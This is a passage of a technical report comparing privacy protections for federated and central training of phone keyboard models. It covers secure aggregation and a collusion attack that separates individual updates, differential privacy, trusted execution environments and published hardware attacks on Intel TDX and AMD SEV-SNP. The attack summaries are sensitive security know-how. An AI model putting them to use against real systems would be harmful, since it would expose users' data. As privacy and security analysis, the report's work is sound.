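The puzzle gets exponentially harder as the number of honest devices in it grows, but in sparse networks it splits into small pieces. When Yu and co-authors simplified networks of 100 or 200 devices, most of the remaining pieces had at most ten devices. This held for random networks, rings, small-world networks (mostly local links with a few long ones) and networks with highly connected hubs.

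### How well the 2026 attack works

The main tests used random networks in which links carry updates both ways. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the attackers' list of candidates included all the true weights:

| Devices and links | Colluding devices | Unequal weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 6 | 98% | 90% |
| 10 and 20 | 7 | 92% | 96% |
| 10 and 20 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
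| 20 and 40 | 14 | 72% | 98% |
| 20 and 40 | 16 | 97% | 100% |

These rates are for networks that Yu and co-authors selected as potentially solvable, so they don't estimate the risk in a network chosen at random. In another test with equal weights, this time with 40 devices, the rate fell to 44% when 24 of the devices colluded.

An attacker's list of possible solutions may include many wrong ones as well as the right one. Yu and co-authors give details for nine successful attacks in which six of ten devices colluded. Attackers who knew their neighbours' identities were left with between 1 and 100 possible solutions, and only one case had a single solution. With seven colluding devices, seven of nine cases had a single solution. Attackers who knew nothing about their neighbours faced up to 11.6 million possible solutions when six devices colluded. Networks with one-way links were even harder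 to attack.

Yu and co-authors then tried to recover training data from the separated updates. They used small colour images, shopping records and Twitter posts, mostly with one record per update. For batches of up to eight images, gradient inversion on the separated updates produced images about as good as those from the original updates. For the posts, the attack recovered an exact numerical representation of the text, but converting it back into words was unreliable. A question about banana slugs was recovered word for word, but a longer complaint about headphones lost most of its content. Some of the wrong solutions also produced recognisable data.

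The paper states several limits:

- The attackers can recover exact updates only in the first round, when everyone starts from the same known parameters. Later they can recover a device's parameters, but not the change it made to them.
- They need at least as many independent sums as there are unknown honest updates. If every device is linked to every other with equal weights, all the sums are the same and the attack fails.
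- They need enough information about the network to rule out wrong solutions.

A federated system could withstand collusion by six of ten devices, though that is a demanding condition. If the same ten devices used the 2017 protocol with $t = 7$ and nobody dropped out, six curious devices and a curious server would learn only the sum of the other four updates. The weakness therefore comes from producing many different sums in each round. The simple subtraction attack can succeed with two colluders, so it is probably the more practical threat.

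Adding noise to the sums disrupted the relations that the 2026 attack relies on. A version of the attack designed to tolerate noise found 25% to 50% of the true weight patterns, which was too few to complete the attack. When each device added noise to its own update, the attackers could still separate out each noisy update, because the relations hold for noisy updates too. Each device's privacy then depended on how much noise it had added.

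### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from an output, whatever method they use. Suppose two datasets $D$ and $D'$ are identical except for one person's data. A randomised training method $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

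If δ is zero, no output can be more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely with the person's data as without it. A small positive δ allows a small probability that this limit fails.

The limit also applies to an attacker's beliefs. If someone believes with probability $q$ that a person's data was in the training set, seeing the output can raise this to at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} q}{e^{\varepsilon} q + 1 - q}$$

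With ε = 1 and a prior belief of 50%, the maximum is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%. Larger values of ε soon allow near certainty:

| ε | Starting from 50%, at most | Starting from 1%, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These figures are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn far less. But with ε = 10, the guarantee alone doesn't rule out an attacker who is almost certain.

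A simple survey reaches the ceiling for ε = 1. Each phone reports whether its owner typed "clinic" this week, giving the true answer with probability 73.1% and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" from one phone is therefore weak evidence about its owner, but the operator can still estimate the total because it knows the error rate. If 10% of a million owners typed the word, about 31.5% of the phones will report "yes", and the operator can use that figure to estimate the original 10%.

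The guarantee doesn't prevent a model from learning facts about groups. If a model learns that people in one street often visit the clinic, a resident may suffer even if they contributed no data.

The guarantee also depends on whether the system protects a single record, such as one message, or everything a user contributes. If ε is 1 per message and a user contributes 100 related messages, the limit for all of them together may be as weak as ε = 100.

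To train a model privately, a system usually caps the size of each contribution and adds random noise. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Federated Learning via Explainable Adaptive Differential Privacy* uses the standard rule for bell-curve (Gaussian) noise:

$$\sigma^2 \ge \frac{2\Delta^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Δ is the most that one record can change the result. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ must be at least 4.8 times Δ. This covers a single release. Each further training round reveals more, so the system has to add up the privacy loss over the whole run.

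### Who adds the noise

If a trusted aggregator adds the noise after combining the updates, it needs to add it only once. If nobody trusts the aggregator, each device has to add the full amount before sending its update. This second arrangement is local differential privacy, and it protects the update even from the server. With $n$ devices and noise of size σ, the error in the average update is

$$\frac{\sigma}{n}\ \text{(noise added after aggregation)} \qquad\qquad \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\ \text{(noise added by each device)}$$

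With 10,000 devices and σ = 4.8, the error is 0.00048 with a trusted aggregator and 0.048 with local noise. Matching the trusted aggregator's accuracy with local noise would take 100 million devices.

Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each device adds noise of only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.048 in this example. That is too little to protect its update alone, but secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum, where the noise adds up to 4.8. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) combines secure aggregation with noise divided among the devices, and also allows for aggregators that stop or leave out messages. The proof for the noise then depends on secure aggregation and on the other devices adding their share. If a third of the devices collude and subtract their own noise, only 3.9 of the 4.8 remains, so designers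 have to plan for this.

Some projects don't add noise because it reduces accuracy. *FPLIER* (2026), a method for finding patterns in biomedical data, uses only secure aggregation, with settings that seem safe in experiments. Those experiments provide evidence about the attacks tested, but no guarantee about how much other attacks could reveal.

### Noise between peers

Peer-to-peer learning has no aggregator to add noise once for everybody. *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) studies two ways to limit how much local noise degrades the model.

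In the first method, a single model travels through the network. The user who holds it takes noisy training steps and passes it to a randomly chosen neighbour. Other users see the model only when it reaches them, often after several more people have added noise. The guarantee therefore limits what one particular user can learn about another, and it can be stronger for pairs who are far apart. It is weaker than local differential privacy, which holds even against an attacker who sees every update.

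Much of the improvement comes from better accounting. Ordinary accounting summarises the privacy loss in one or two numbers, which can overstate the total after many rounds. Li and colleagues instead use *f*-differential privacy, which specifies the lowest rate of missed cases an attacker can achieve for each rate of false alarms. This more exact description lets them add less noise and still prove the same ε. They tested it on handwritten digits with δ = 0.00001:

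| Network | Accounting | ε = 10 | ε = 8 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every user linked to every other | Earlier method | 86.7% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Every user linked to every other | *f*-differential privacy | 89.1% | 88.5% | 86.9% |
| Sparse but well connected | Earlier method | 79.7% | 76.3% | 64.7% |
| Sparse but well connected | *f*-differential privacy | 85.4% | 84.0% | 79.2% |

In the sparse network, lowering ε from 10 to 5 reduced accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 15 points under the earlier method. But even ε = 5 allows a 50% belief to rise to 99.3%. Simple image models trained without noise usually exceed 98% accuracy on these digits, so even a weak formal guarantee may reduce accuracy substantially, although noise may not explain the whole gap.

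The second method resembles secure aggregation. Each pair of neighbours shares a random number that one adds and the other subtracts, and each user also adds some independent noise. If $m$ users are outside the colluding group, the privacy loss is

$$\mu = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{m\,\sigma_{\text{own}}^2} + \frac{1 - 1/m}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + \lambda_2\,\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{own}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{shared}}$ are the sizes of the independent and shared noise, and $\lambda_2$ measures how well connected the network is. A smaller μ means stronger privacy. As the shared noise grows, the second term disappears, and the loss approaches what a trusted aggregator would achieve with the same total noise. The method works less well in a poorly connected network, and it assumes that colluders don't know the numbers that honest pairs share.

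*Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Federated Learning via Explainable Adaptive Differential Privacy* proposes a different method for devices in a ring. The method records the noise already in the shared model, so that each device adds only what is missing. If the model has noise of size 4.8 and needs 5.0, the next device adds noise of size 1.4, because 4.8² + 1.4² = 5.0². The total noise then grows only logarithmically with the number of devices and rounds.

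The paper argues that this protects against someone who sees every model passed round the ring, because each model is differentially private on its own. However, that guarantee doesn't cover pairs of models. An attacker who sees the model before and after a device's turn can subtract one from the other, which cancels the earlier noise and leaves the device's change with noise of only 1.4. Secure sums similarly stop being secure when attackers can compare them.

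### Adding numbers while they are encrypted

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. For example, if three devices encrypt 4, 7 and 1, the server can combine the encrypted values, and someone with the key can decrypt the result to get 12. If the encryption is sound, a server without the key learns neither the individual numbers nor the total.

The guarantee from homomorphic encryption depends on who has the secret key. If all devices share one key, any device that colludes with the server can decrypt everyone's update. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* studies schemes with several secret keys, which are meant to avoid relying on one key.

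Homomorphic encryption takes a lot of computing power and memory. The paper on devices in a ring describes it as impractical for large peer-to-peer systems of devices with limited hardware, which would include many wireless sensors. The encryption also doesn't limit what the model reveals once decrypted, so a system that publishes its model still needs differential privacy.

### The guarantees compared

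Several of these protections also work with central training. An operator can add noise while training on a central dataset, and users can add noise to their data before they upload it. Trusted execution environments, the isolated hardware that Google now uses for Gboard, can process data in both central and decentralised training.

| Protection | What it hides | From whom | Main assumptions | Cost | Needs decentralised training? |
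|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link encryption | Content of messages in transit | Eavesdroppers | Only the two ends have the keys | Small | No |
| Secure aggregation with a server | Individual updates, but not their sum | The server and a limited number of colluding devices | Enough honest devices; all receive the same model | 1.7 to 3.6 times the traffic in the 2017 examples; poisoning is harder to detect | Yes, but federated learning is enough |
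| Secure aggregation between peers | Individual updates, but not each neighbourhood's sum | A curious neighbour acting alone | At least two honest contributors per sum; nobody compares overlapping sums | A separate protocol run in each neighbourhood | Yes, peer-to-peer learning |
| Differential privacy, noise added by each device | Most of one record's or user's influence on each message | Everyone else, including the aggregator | Each device adds its noise correctly; ε is small over the whole run | Largest loss of accuracy | No |
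| Differential privacy, noise added after aggregation | Most of one record's or user's influence on the result | Anyone who sees only the result | The aggregator is trustworthy; ε is small over the whole run | Smaller loss of accuracy | No |
| Small noise shares with secure aggregation | Individual updates, and most of one record's or user's influence on the sum | The server and anyone who sees the result | Secure aggregation holds; enough devices add their share | Extra traffic and some loss of accuracy | Yes, but federated learning is enough |
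| Homomorphic encryption | The numbers the server processes | A server without the key | No key holder helps the server | Heavy use of computing power and memory | No |
| Trusted execution environment | Data during processing | The machine's operator | The hardware keeps its secrets | Special hardware | No |

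## Can a central system be protected just as well?

Premise 2 assumes that a central store holds everyone's complete data in readable form, protected by a single safeguard. An operator can change all of these conditions without moving the training onto phones.

### Making a breach smaller

What an intruder can take depends on how much data arrives, how long the operator keeps it, and how much of it one set of credentials opens. If $u$ records arrive each day, the operator deletes each after $R$ days, the intruder stays for $D$ days, and the stolen credentials open a fraction $a$ of the store, the loss is

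$$L = a\,u\,(R + D)$$

Suppose a million users each upload one sentence a day and an intruder has access for a day. If the operator keeps sentences for three years and one password opens everything, the breach exposes about 1.1 billion sentences. Deleting sentences after 30 days reduces that to 31 million. Also dividing the store into 20 equal parts with separate credentials reduces it to 1.55 million, if the intruder gets into only one part. Collecting only a tenth of the sentences then reduces it to 155,000.

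Deletion gives much less protection against an intruder who stays in the system. The intruders at SK Telecom stayed for more than three and a half years. At this rate, over 1.3 billion sentences would arrive in that time.

Deletion also has to reach every backup. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that deletes decryption keys instead of the data. Phones encrypt each upload with a key that has an expiry date. When the key service erases the matching decryption key, every copy of the upload becomes unreadable. The service relies on the operator's clock, so outsiders can't verify that keys expire on time. But an operator who set the clock far back would gain little, because new keys would look expired to the phones, which would then stop uploading.

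Another option is to split each record between two companies. If a phone's owner visited the clinic 4 times, the phone can pick a random number from 0 to 99, say 37, and send it to one company. It sends 67 to the other, because 37 + 67 = 104, which wraps round to 4. Neither number reveals anything alone. Each company adds up the numbers it received from all the phones, and the two sums together give the total number of visits.

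If each company has an independent 2% yearly chance of a breach, the chance that both are breached in the same year is 0.04%. Splitting the data therefore makes leaks rarer but outages more common, because the service stops if either company is offline. Copying the data has the opposite effect. Splitting also doesn't protect the data if the companies collude, and training a neural network on split data takes far more computing than adding up visits.

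Access controls can't distinguish a thief with valid credentials from the rightful user, as Uber found. In ordinary central training, the program must also read the text at some point, so whoever controls the machine can read it too.

### Hardware that keeps the operator out

Trusted execution environments are meant to remove that last weakness. A cloud server usually runs many virtual machines (software versions of separate computers) under a control program called the hypervisor. Normally, whoever controls the hypervisor can read everything in the virtual machines. With AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and blocks the hypervisor from reading or changing it.

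*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), which describes a system at Meta, defines the two guarantees of such hardware. Confidentiality means that the state of the running code stays secret unless the code publishes it. Integrity means that nobody can affect the code except by giving it permitted input. The paper adds that these guarantees are valuable only if a phone can verify, before it sends anything, that the right program is running on real protected hardware.

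Remote attestation supplies that proof. On AMD's chips, as Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain, it works roughly as follows:

1. When the virtual machine starts, a security processor on the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in its memory.
2. The virtual machine asks the security processor for a report, which contains the fingerprint, the machine's settings and the firmware version.
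3. The security processor signs the report with a key that is unique to that chip and firmware version.
4. The person or program checking the report traces the signature back to AMD through a chain of certificates, and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
5. If everything matches, the checker releases the data or the key that decrypts it.

If an engineer adds a line to the training program that copies out the sentence about the clinic, the program's fingerprint changes and the machine gets no decryption key. In Google's design, each phone checks only the key service, which runs in protected hardware. The key service checks every machine that requests a key, so the training machines can start long after the phones have uploaded their data.

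The same barrier applies to intruders, because someone who takes over the operator's servers gains only the operator's powers. By contrast, a stolen administrator's password would open an ordinary store of encrypted files. The hardware does not help if the approved program has a flaw or releases too much information. It also leaves side channels, such as the length of encrypted data, the program's timing and its memory access pattern.

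*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) argues that Google's design keeps data private as long as either the hardware works as promised or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. But the paper excludes physical attacks, side channels and processor flaws from the threats the first version can withstand. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip maker and the operator do not collude.

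### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have since shown that the hardware can fail in several ways. TEE.fail, an attack reported in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), records the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The encryption is deterministic, so repeated data can produce recognisable repeats. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used these repeats to extract the keys used for Intel's attestation reports. Their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

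In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited another gap. The processor can't detect whether encrypted memory is up to date. Their device makes the memory discard new data, and the processor carries on with the old data. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first such attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system.

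Other attacks need no physical access. Shen and Qin extracted a secret built into AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that leaves part of AMD's memory protection switched off at start-up, and *SKYFALL* describes one that recovers data left in the processor's cache.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the server's software | Forged Intel reports; signing keys taken from an AMD virtual machine |
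| DDRop | One brief visit, $159 of parts and control of the server's software | Protected memory read and reports forged on Intel TDX |
| Shen and Qin's attack | Control of the server's software and firmware | Forged AMD reports for any firmware version |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, and a device such as a graphics card | AMD-protected memory read and altered; reports faked |
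| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | A disk-encryption key recovered from a test machine |

Forged reports are especially serious because phones and key services would trust a machine with no protection. Chuang and colleagues could use a key stolen from one Intel machine to sign false reports for any other. Google's access rules shut out AMD machines with known flaws by requiring a minimum firmware version, but an attacker who can forge the version number can get round that rule.

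The attestation protocol can also fail even when the hardware works. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research in which a client checked a genuine server but encrypted its data to a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), AMD listed firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026, and planned to send server makers further updates in November and December. But Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors. Both companies consider physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users must trust their cloud provider.

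That advice fits poorly with a system meant to work without such trust. A company that runs its own data centres can send a technician to any server, and De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering in transit and government compulsion as ways to get access. These were demonstrations by researchers, some of them from Google, not thefts of users' data. But they show that the guarantee is weaker against the operator than against a remote intruder, who would need both high-level control of the servers and a working hardware attack.

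### Google's keyboard since 2017

In the first years of federated learning at Google, users' text stayed on their phones. The server combined updates as they arrived, with no formal limit on what the updates revealed. Google's researchers acknowledge in *Federated Learning in Practice* that a dishonest or compromised provider could have analysed individual updates.

Between 2021 and 2024, Google added secure aggregation and differential privacy. It launched more than 30 Gboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. These guarantees held only if Google's server added the noise as claimed, which users could not check.

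The researchers argue that where the computing happens matters less than who can see the data. In their view, encryption and protected hardware can hide each person's data from Google as effectively as keeping it on the phone did, and can also let outsiders check what the server does. They also had practical reasons to favour central training, since phones could train models of only about 10 to 20 million parameters and the server had to wait until enough phones were idle and charging.

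Google first used the new approach for statistics. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) reports that Google found new words for Gboard this way, and that a language model inside protected hardware labelled transcripts from Android's Recorder app. Only noisy counts of the labels left the hardware. Google began using the approach for training in 2026.

Daly and colleagues compared the old and new systems on several models. For the Japanese model, the old system used data from only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices in 38 days, and favoured those available more often. The new system used all 17.8 million uploads it collected, and could spread them evenly over training. For an English model, this cut the maximum number of rounds that used any one device's data from eight to three, so the same amount of noise gave stronger privacy.

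In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model from the new system matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The privacy loss, measured by a quantity called zCDP and written ρ, fell from 0.641 to 0.215. A standard formula converts this to ε:

$$\varepsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

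With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the value Google used for its earlier models, ε falls from about 8.3 to 4.7. That is a real improvement, but a 50% belief that someone's data was used could still rise to about 99%.

The key service also stops the operator from repeating a training round to get a second result with different noise. Averaging many such results would remove the noise. After a crash, the program can therefore restart only from a point after the last result it released.

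Google's operators can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses, but not their contents. The larger models that motivated the change have not yet appeared; the biggest so far has 10 million parameters.

### Apple's two approaches

Apple has trained models for Siri's speech recognition and its QuickType keyboard with federated learning, according to Daly and colleagues. Eichner and colleagues write that the system adds up updates in memory and uses differential privacy, but that Apple had not published the system's source code for either the phone or the server.

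Apple is more open about Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for the phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires the servers to use personal data only to answer the request, not to keep it afterwards, and never to show it to anyone else, including Apple's staff. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that these rules could not hold for training, because a trained model retains something of its data. Private Cloud Compute therefore shows how a company can protect data during central processing, but it is not an example of private central training.

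Private Cloud Compute offers some protection against the hardware attacks. In 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, with Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Entries can be added to the ledger but not changed, which should make it harder to substitute other hardware undetected. For parts that could leak user data, the software checks use at least two sources of trust from independent vendors, so one stolen signing key should not be enough to defeat them. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

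### Federated learning inside mobile networks

The 5G standards also provide for federated learning, but between operators' analytics functions rather than between phones. These functions, called NWDAFs, use network data to predict things such as congestion. 3GPP's *6.2C Federated Learning among Multiple NWDAFs* lets functions in different areas train a model together by exchanging models and results, without moving their input data to one place.

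Each function may already hold data about many subscribers in its area, so this arrangement replaces one national store with several regional ones. This limits what a single break-in can expose, but it does not keep anyone's data on their own phone.

The security provisions mostly concern who may take part. 3GPP (2023) studied how to authorise the members of a federated learning group, and 3GPP requires a function to obtain an access token before it can collect data through the network's data-collection service. A later 3GPP draft covers vertical federated learning, in which the participants hold different facts about the same people. An operator might have records of where subscribers go, while an outside app has records of what they buy. Tokens can keep outsiders from joining the group, but they don't limit what an authorised member can work out from the models it receives.

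### Two designs against the same attackers

The central design in this comparison resembles Google's new system. Phones encrypt their text for protected hardware, the keys expire, and the hardware releases only differentially private models. In the plain federated design, phones send updates to a server over TLS, with no secure aggregation or added noise.

| Attacker | Protected central design | Plain federated design | Which reveals less? |
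|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper, TLS works | Size and timing of one upload | Size and timing of traffic in many rounds | Central, slightly |
| Eavesdropper, TLS fails | Text still encrypted for the hardware | Readable updates | Central |
| Curious server operator | Noisy models, and which uploads each round uses | Every phone's individual update | Central |
| Active attacker in control of the server, hardware holds | Much the same as the curious operator | Updates from altered models, which can contain exact records | Central |
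| Active attacker in control of the server, hardware fails | Raw text of every upload whose key has not expired | The same as in the row above | Usually federated |

An active attacker who controls only some phones can poison either model. In the central design, those phones can send false text, but the training program caps each contribution's influence, whereas in the federated design they can send updates of any size. Unlike in traditional central training, the central design's operator cannot look through the examples for false ones, so any check has to be part of the approved program.

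The table shows that keeping raw data on the phone is not enough to make federated training safer than central training on a well-protected server. It does not show that central training is safer in general, because the federated design would do better with secure aggregation and differential privacy.

The choice between these two designs depends largely on two probabilities. Let $c$ be the yearly chance that an attacker takes over the server, $h$ the chance that this attacker can also defeat the hardware, and $r$ the chance of rebuilding a particular sentence from the updates. The server then adds these risks to the phone's own:

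$$\text{central: } c\,h \qquad\qquad \text{federated: } c\,r$$

With $c$ = 2%, $h$ = 10% and $r$ = 5%, the added risk is 0.2% for the central design and 0.1% for the federated one. If $r$ were 20%, the federated design's added risk would be 0.4%. Nobody has measured $h$ or $r$ for a real keyboard. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 are a reason to raise any estimate of $h$, particularly for an attacker who can enter the data centre.

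The size of the worst loss also differs. An attacker who defeated the hardware at the right moment could read all 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model. In a plain federated system running at the pace of Google's old one, with 6,500 phones per round and about 79 rounds a day, an intruder could collect roughly 500,000 updates a day and recover readable text from only some of them.

### What users can check

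In ordinary central training, users have to trust what the operator says about how long it keeps their data and who can access it. With federated learning, an expert can inspect the app and its network traffic to confirm that users' text stays on the phone, but can't see what the server does with the model updates.

Google's new system lets outsiders check more of the server. The access rules contain the full training program, and anyone can rebuild the server software from its public source code and compare fingerprints. Because the rules must appear in a public log, Google can't secretly give one phone different rules from another. Outsiders still can't confirm that keys expire on time or that the chips work as promised.

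Phones also check only that the rules are in the log, not that they protect privacy. If Google published a program that released too much information, phones could still upload their data to it. Eichner and colleagues expect users or auditors to be able to detect such a mistake, but somebody has to read the code, and that may happen only after phones have uploaded their data.
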